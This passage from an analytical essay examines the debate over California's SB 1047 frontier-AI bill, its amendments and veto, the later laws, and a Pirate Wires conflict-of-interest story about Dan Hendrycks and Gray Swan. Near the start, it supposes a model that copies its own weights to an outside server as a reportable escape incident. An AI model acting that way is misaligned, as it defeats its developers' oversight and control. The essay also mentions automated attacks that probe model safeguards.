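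If a user asked a model to book a flight and it also reserved a hotel room, the developer would not have had to report it. If the model copied its own weights to an outside server and then did nothing, the developer probably would have had to report it, because an escaped model makes a catastrophe more likely. So Friedman was right that an incident could count before it had done any damage, but wrong that harmless behavior would count. The June amendments may have misled her because they removed a second qualifier from the item itself, presumably because the opening made it redundant. Somebody who read the item alone would see no limit.

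She made a similar slip with critical harms. She described one as a model "autonomously engaging in [deleterious] conduct", where the bracketed word replaced a reference to crimes in California's Penal Code. The substitution made a fairly specific definition look vague.

### Unelected regulators and the rest of the country

The Frontier Model Division would have worked under a five-member board. Friedman, drawing on the Context Fund, an AI policy group, described the two bodies as an unelected cabal with "unilateral power" to set and enforce safety standards. Like most regulators, the board's members would have been appointed. The governor would have chosen three, subject to Senate confirmation, with one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other two.

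Developers had to consider the Division's guidance but didn't have to follow it, and only the Attorney General could take them to court. Friedman also wrote that from 2027 the Division could change the thresholds "as it sees fit", but it would have had to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards, and it could not have changed the $100 million floor. It could still have changed the computing threshold, and so decided which companies the law covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also saw that problem, and created the board partly to supervise the Division.

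Friedman was right that the bill reached beyond California. Wiener himself had said that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were. Dean W. Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, developed the argument further in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, shortly before the Assembly vote. He wrote that software is expensive to build but cheap to distribute, so the first large government to regulate it can set the rules for everyone. He called this the "Sacramento Effect".

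Wiener answered that Congress wouldn't act. That may be a good reason to want a state law, but Texans still can't vote in California. On the other hand, a state that couldn't regulate companies selling to its own residents would have to give up much of its consumer protection, including the privacy law that Wiener cited as a precedent.

### Open-source models

Solana had made the broadest claim on May 31, in "Bugman vs. The Robots" ("bugman" is internet slang for a soulless conformist, in this case Wiener). He wrote that the bill would "effectively ban open-source AI development in the state". Open-source developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and alter it.

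SB 1047 could not have banned any open model then in existence, since none was large enough. The bill's opponents feared its shutdown requirement most, because developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers. According to Brookings, versions of the bill before June clearly applied this requirement only to models under the developer's control. The June amendments made this less clear by requiring a shutdown capability for "a covered model" without that limit, so critics who complained later in the summer had some basis for doing so.

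Liability was the more serious problem. Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might have found it unreasonable to publish a dangerous model that anybody could alter so easily. Ball's prediction of the "gradual death of frontier open-source AI" is therefore easier to defend than Solana's claim of a ban, since Ball was writing only about the largest future models.

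Whether that would have been bad depends on how dangerous those models become, and Solana saw this. If engineers really were building a synthetic God, he asked, did anyone want it "open-sourced for any hostile foreign government to clone"? His question is close to the best argument for the bill. Solana, who worked at a venture capital firm himself, complained that "attention-starved venture capitalists" treated such questions as unacceptable.

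Founders Fund, which employed the editor of Pirate Wires, also had an interest in the outcome. It had bought shares in OpenAI, which was one of the few companies likely to have to comply with the bill and came out against it in August. Friedman told her readers that the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, and Ball's essay is largely about the influence of effective altruists on Wiener, but neither article mentions that the editor worked for Founders Fund.

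### What the August amendments changed

Friedman thought the July version was unlikely to change much. A month later, lawmakers changed it substantially.

| | July 2024 | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Annual filing by a senior officer | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with civil penalties for lying |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
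| State oversight | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No Division; a board to update thresholds and issue guidance |
| Shutdown capability | "A covered model", plus copies the developer controls | Only models and copies the developer controls |
| Fine-tuned models | At least 3×10^25 operations | The same, at a cost of more than $10 million |
| Lawsuits | Possible over negligent safety practices before any harm | Only once critical harm is imminent or has occurred |
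| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

These changes resolved the perjury objection and removed most of the new bureaucracy. They also partly answered the complaint about vagueness, because courts have applied the standard of reasonable care for centuries. The bill still reached beyond California, and the audits would now start two years earlier. Brookings considered the limit on lawsuits, which Anthropic had requested, the most important change.

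The $10 million floor addressed Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that the bill covered fine-tuning at any cost. Brookings calls that complaint a misreading, which is a little unfair because the July definition Friedman quoted had no dollar floor for fine-tuning. But if 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3×10^25 cost about $30 million, more than most start-ups could have spent.

### The veto and the campaign behind it

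The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate approved the amended version 30–9 the next day, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Friedman had predicted that the bill would pass easily and that the outcome would depend on Newsom.

Newsom's stated reasons mostly differed from hers. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a company was using its model for anything risky. He shared the general worry about holding back innovation, but he wrote that California might well be justified in acting alone if Congress did nothing, which amounts to rejecting the objection about reach.

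A veto message is a public justification and may leave out some reasons. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* attributed the veto to lobbying, saying that Newsom "buckled under industry pressure". Meta and Google wrote to lawmakers against the bill, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported, and so did Y Combinator with more than 130 founders. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, described "frantic pushback", some of it from companies and AI leaders that had earlier called for regulation. Pluribus News counted more than 150 organizations and people who spoke out against the bill, more than three times the number who supported it. Nancy Pelosi and two members of Congress from Silicon Valley, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, also opposed it.

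There is no good evidence that Pirate Wires changed the outcome. It also wasn't early to the issue. From the New World, another newsletter hostile to the bill, had been warning about it since about April. Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to CA’s AI Bill as it Nears Vote*, published on August 13, mainly reported what others had done the week before, including a 14-page letter from Andreessen Horowitz to Wiener. Pirate Wires may have given technology executives arguments to repeat, or persuaded a few undecided ones, but nobody has traced an amendment or a vote to it. Its one visible effect that summer was on Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who said he would divest from a start-up after the outlet wrote about it.

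### The laws that followed

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) called the bill's contents "commonsense guardrails". It drew on recommendations from a working group that Newsom had set up after rejecting SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The bill does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability, and it has no general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

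New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks too. Fines will reach $1 million for a first violation.

It is unclear how much attention Pirate Wires paid to California's SB 53 or the New York law. Friedman's complaint about perjury has little bearing on SB 53, which relies on civil penalties, but her complaint about one state setting rules for the whole country has become more pressing. A lab that does business in both states will have 15 days to report a serious incident to California and 72 hours to report one to New York.

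## The conflict-of-interest story about Dan Hendrycks

Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, after finishing a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. The center published the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Hinton, Bengio and Altman signed. TIME reported that Hendrycks also became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. By 2024 the center had a lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047.

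On July 16, 2024, while the bill was going through the Assembly, Gray Swan, a start-up co-founded by Hendrycks that sold tools for testing and securing AI models, announced its public launch. In *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill*, Brandon Gorrell (2024) wrote in Pirate Wires that this "could be a significant conflict of interest". One landing page dates the article June 19, which must be a mistake, since Gorrell describes testimony that Hendrycks gave on July 2. Pirate Wires (2024) dates it July 19 on its main site.

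### From Wiener's office to Gray Swan

Gorrell argues that Hendrycks could profit from a market he had helped create. In Gorrell's account, Senator Wiener contacted the Center for AI Safety about regulating AI, and the center set up the Action Fund. Wiener asked the fund to co-sponsor his bill, which the fund "in all but name" wrote. Hendrycks seemed to have been deeply involved throughout. The bill would require outside audits of the largest models, and Gray Swan sold products that might help companies pass them.

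Most of this is public, and some of it comes from the people Gorrell was criticizing. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, had said on a podcast in May that the center created the fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept contacting it. American charities face limits on lobbying, so they commonly set up sister organizations that can do more of it. Hendrycks had posted a long defense of the bill soon after Wiener introduced it. Gray Swan's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

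The claim that the fund wrote the bill is weaker. Calvin had said on the same podcast that the fund gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff "made the final call". Pirate Wires printed his answer, but Gorrell dismissed it as possibly "an issue of semantics". The difference is more than semantic. In the hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), Wiener describes hundreds of conversations about AI starting in early 2023, and a detailed outline of the bill that he published that September. Calvin told 80,000 Hours, a podcast with roots in effective altruism, that Wiener then looked for organizations to help turn the outline into legislation, and that the co-sponsors put "additional technical meat on the bones".

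Scott Alexander, a blogger close to the rationalists who supported the bill, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that it owed "much of its specifics" to the three co-sponsors. He credited one of them, a progressive economic group, with the plan for a public computing cluster. So the Action Fund probably drafted much of SB 1047, as sponsors of California bills often do, but Gorrell gives little credit to the senator or the other two co-sponsors.

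### Would the bill have made Gray Swan money?

Gray Swan launched with two products. Shade automatically attacks a customer's AI model to find where its safeguards fail, and Cygnet is a language model built to resist such attacks. Gorrell thought both were well placed to benefit if SB 1047 became law.

Critics had raised the conflict online before the story ran, and Hendrycks had already replied to them on July 17. He said the bill's audits were the kind an accounting firm like PwC performs, checking "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", and would not judge whether a developer's testing was good enough. He added that Gray Swan did not intend or plan to offer such audits, and that he was not involved in any work of that kind.

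The bill's text mostly supports him. *SB 1047*, as amended that August, called for an independent yearly audit "of compliance" with the developer's duties. But those duties included not releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It's hard to see how an auditor could check compliance with that without forming some view of the tests.

Gorrell called Hendrycks's answers "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". He complained that Hendrycks had denied only an intention or a plan to sell audits, which was a weak objection because a person can't say much more than that about the future. He also made the good point that even an accounting-style audit needs something to examine, which a tool like Shade could produce. Gray Swan could benefit without being the auditor, because it sold tests and the bill would make developers test their models.

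Gorrell had better evidence for this than he realized. He mentioned that Gray Swan had won a contract from the British government, and Contracts Finder (2024), the government's procurement site, confirms a direct award of £128,770. He took the contract mainly as a sign that the company was close to regulators and might "sponsor similar legislation in the UK", which is pure speculation. The stronger evidence is that the contract was for "Robust Safeguards and Offensive Cyber Capability Measurement". Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure were among the critical harms that SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against. Gray Swan had therefore already sold one government roughly the kind of measurement that the largest labs would have needed under the bill.

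Calvin told 80,000 Hours that complying with the bill would probably add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training a model. For a $100 million model, the smallest the bill covered, that means $1 million to $9 million. The labs would have spent much of it on their own staff. Wiener told the Assembly hearing that all the large labs had already promised to run safety evaluations, so much of this spending might have happened without a law. Still, one customer of that size would have mattered to a start-up whose British contract was worth £128,770.

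Gorrell therefore had good reason to write that Hendrycks "could stand to benefit financially", but he went well beyond the evidence in claiming that Hendrycks could gain "enormous power" over the industry by setting its safety standards and controlling how they were enforced. The Attorney General would have enforced the bill, which gave Gray Swan no official role, and any competitor could have sold the same kind of tests.

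### Two editor's notes

The first version of the article gave more support for that larger claim. It said the bill would let the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state regulator, designate outside auditors. The agency could then have endorsed Hendrycks's company. Pirate Wires corrected its description of the bill in an editor's note, explaining that the bill only allowed third-party audits and compliance partners.

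The mistake may have come from an old draft. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill's March version, describes a process the Division was to set up for accrediting third parties, who would then certify that developers followed its standards. To its credit, Pirate Wires corrected the error openly, but it left its conclusion about controlling enforcement unchanged.

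The second note concerned the order of events. Calvin told the outlet that the center created the Action Fund after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". Pirate Wires added a step to its account, writing that Wiener contacted the center, the center set up the fund, and Wiener then approached the fund about co-sponsoring. But by Calvin's account, the request to co-sponsor came before the fund existed. The difference matters little because Wiener made the first contact in both versions, which weakens any suggestion that Hendrycks went looking for a legislator to create a market for him.

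### The Open Philanthropy money

Gorrell wrote that the Center for AI Safety had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy, which he called effective altruism's "philanthropy arm". The movement has no such arm, and his figure was a little low. The grants listed with Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* come to about $12.5 million:

| Grant | Amount |
|---|---|
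| General support, November 2022 | $5,160,000 |
| Philosophy fellowship and research prizes, February 2023 | $1,433,000 |
| General support, April 2023 | $4,025,729 |
| Exit grant, October 2023 | $1,866,559 |

Without the last grant, the total is $10.6 million, which is probably where "around $10m" came from. Open Philanthropy described the last grant as an "exit grant" to cover about a year of the center's operations, so it had arranged to end its general support about four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. That would have been useful context for readers who thought of the center as part of Open Philanthropy. The grants have no bearing on whether Hendrycks stood to gain from Gray Swan.

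### What he told the legislators

A person can have a conflict of interest without a bad motive. Even an honest judge should not hear a company's case while owning its shares. Gorrell showed that Hendrycks had a stake that the bill might make more valuable, but not that this was why Hendrycks supported the bill. The evidence suggests it wasn't. Hendrycks had been warning about AI in public well before Gray Swan launched, and he says he turned down about $20 million in xAI equity, which would have been an easier way to get rich from AI.

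Gorrell came close to making a stronger complaint when he brought up the July 2 hearing. Hendrycks introduced himself to the Assembly Judiciary Committee as an AI researcher and the director of the Center for AI Safety, and described his work on a mathematical function used inside ChatGPT and on a test related to weapons of mass destruction, made with the company Scale AI. He did not mention Gray Swan then or when he spoke again later in the hearing.

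Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who testified against the bill, named his companies and told the committee that he had co-founded four, three of which were commercializing some form of AI. He probably meant this as a credential, but it let legislators take his interests into account, which they could not do with Hendrycks.

Hendrycks may have stayed silent because Gray Swan was still two weeks from its launch, and start-ups often have good commercial reasons to keep quiet. But the British government had named the company on a public website in January. Hendrycks could have said that he had co-founded an AI safety company without revealing much, and doing so would have spared him most of what followed.

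### Hendrycks gives up his stake

On July 25, six days after the article, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks had decided to divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". He would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. The company said it took no position on SB 1047, was not and would not become a compliance auditor, and had a business model that did not depend on the bill.

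This was a firmer denial than Hendrycks had given, but it mostly addressed audits. Gorrell's better point was about testing tools, and the company answered it only by saying, in general terms, that Gray Swan and the bill dealt with "very different aspects" of AI safety. The company's British work on cyber capabilities makes that hard to accept. The company also called Hendrycks "one of our advisors" who had been "associated with" the bill, which understated his role, since he had co-founded the company and testified for the bill. Gorrell had already objected when Hendrycks called himself just an adviser.

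Giving up the equity dealt with the problem anyway. The timing was also useful, because the August amendments moved the audits, and any business they might create, two years earlier. Gray Swan didn't mention Pirate Wires in its announcement, and others had made the same accusation first, so the article was probably one of several causes of the decision. Alexander later wrote that Hendrycks had divested. Neither he nor the company said how large the stake was or what happened to the shares.

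Gray Swan seems to have done well enough without the bill. In August 2024, Contracts Finder listed a £440,000 British contract with "Grey Swan Security Inc" for more tests of offensive cyber capability and of the safeguards on AI agents. The spelling differs, but the work is so similar that this is very likely the same company. The contract somewhat supports its claim that it didn't need SB 1047, though a law requiring such tests could have brought it more customers.

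Fortune (2024) was still reporting the accusation in November 2024, after the bill had failed. It said critics had alleged a conflict because SB 1047 would require companies to "use auditing tools". The bill did require audits, but the dispute was over whether companies would need tools like Gray Swan's to prepare for them.

Supporters of the bill made mistakes in Hendrycks's favor. Alexander wrote after the veto that Hendrycks had a reputation for being incorruptible, having given away about $20 million in equity after "trolls" tried to use it against him. He had to add a footnote saying that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less and that the $20 million was the xAI equity Hendrycks says he declined. The word "trolls" is also unfair to Gorrell, who, whatever his tone, had found a real financial interest, quoted Hendrycks's replies and corrected an error.

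Alexander also applied the conflict-of-interest charge to the bill's opponents. He quoted a complaint about Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had written an op-ed against SB 1047 that opponents in Congress cited. Li had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent of the bill, and neither the op-ed nor the congressional statements mentioned this.

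### Gorrell's method, applied to Pirate Wires

Pirate Wires is open to the same complaint. Like Friedman's article, Gorrell's carries no disclosure that Solana worked for Founders Fund, an OpenAI shareholder. A reader could make an argument much like Gorrell's from these facts. Founders Fund owned part of a company that the bill would have burdened, and it employed a man whose outlet repeatedly published articles against the bill. One of those articles accused a man who testified for the bill of a conflict of interest, and about two months later the governor vetoed the bill. All of this is accurate, but it doesn't prove that anybody wrote anything to protect OpenAI's share price.

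The two cases aren't equal. Hendrycks owned his stake personally, but it is unclear whether Solana had any money in the fund that held the OpenAI shares. Hendrycks was also asking legislators to pass a law that his organization had helped draft. People who do that owe the public more candor than people who write about the law, so Gorrell was right to hold him to a high standard.

But it is odd that Pirate Wires left out its own interest in an article about undisclosed interests. Five months later, it showed that it knew how to write a disclosure when it told readers that Polymarket was an advertiser. One sentence about Founders Fund would have been enough here, and it would not have weakened Gorrell's findings about Gray Swan.
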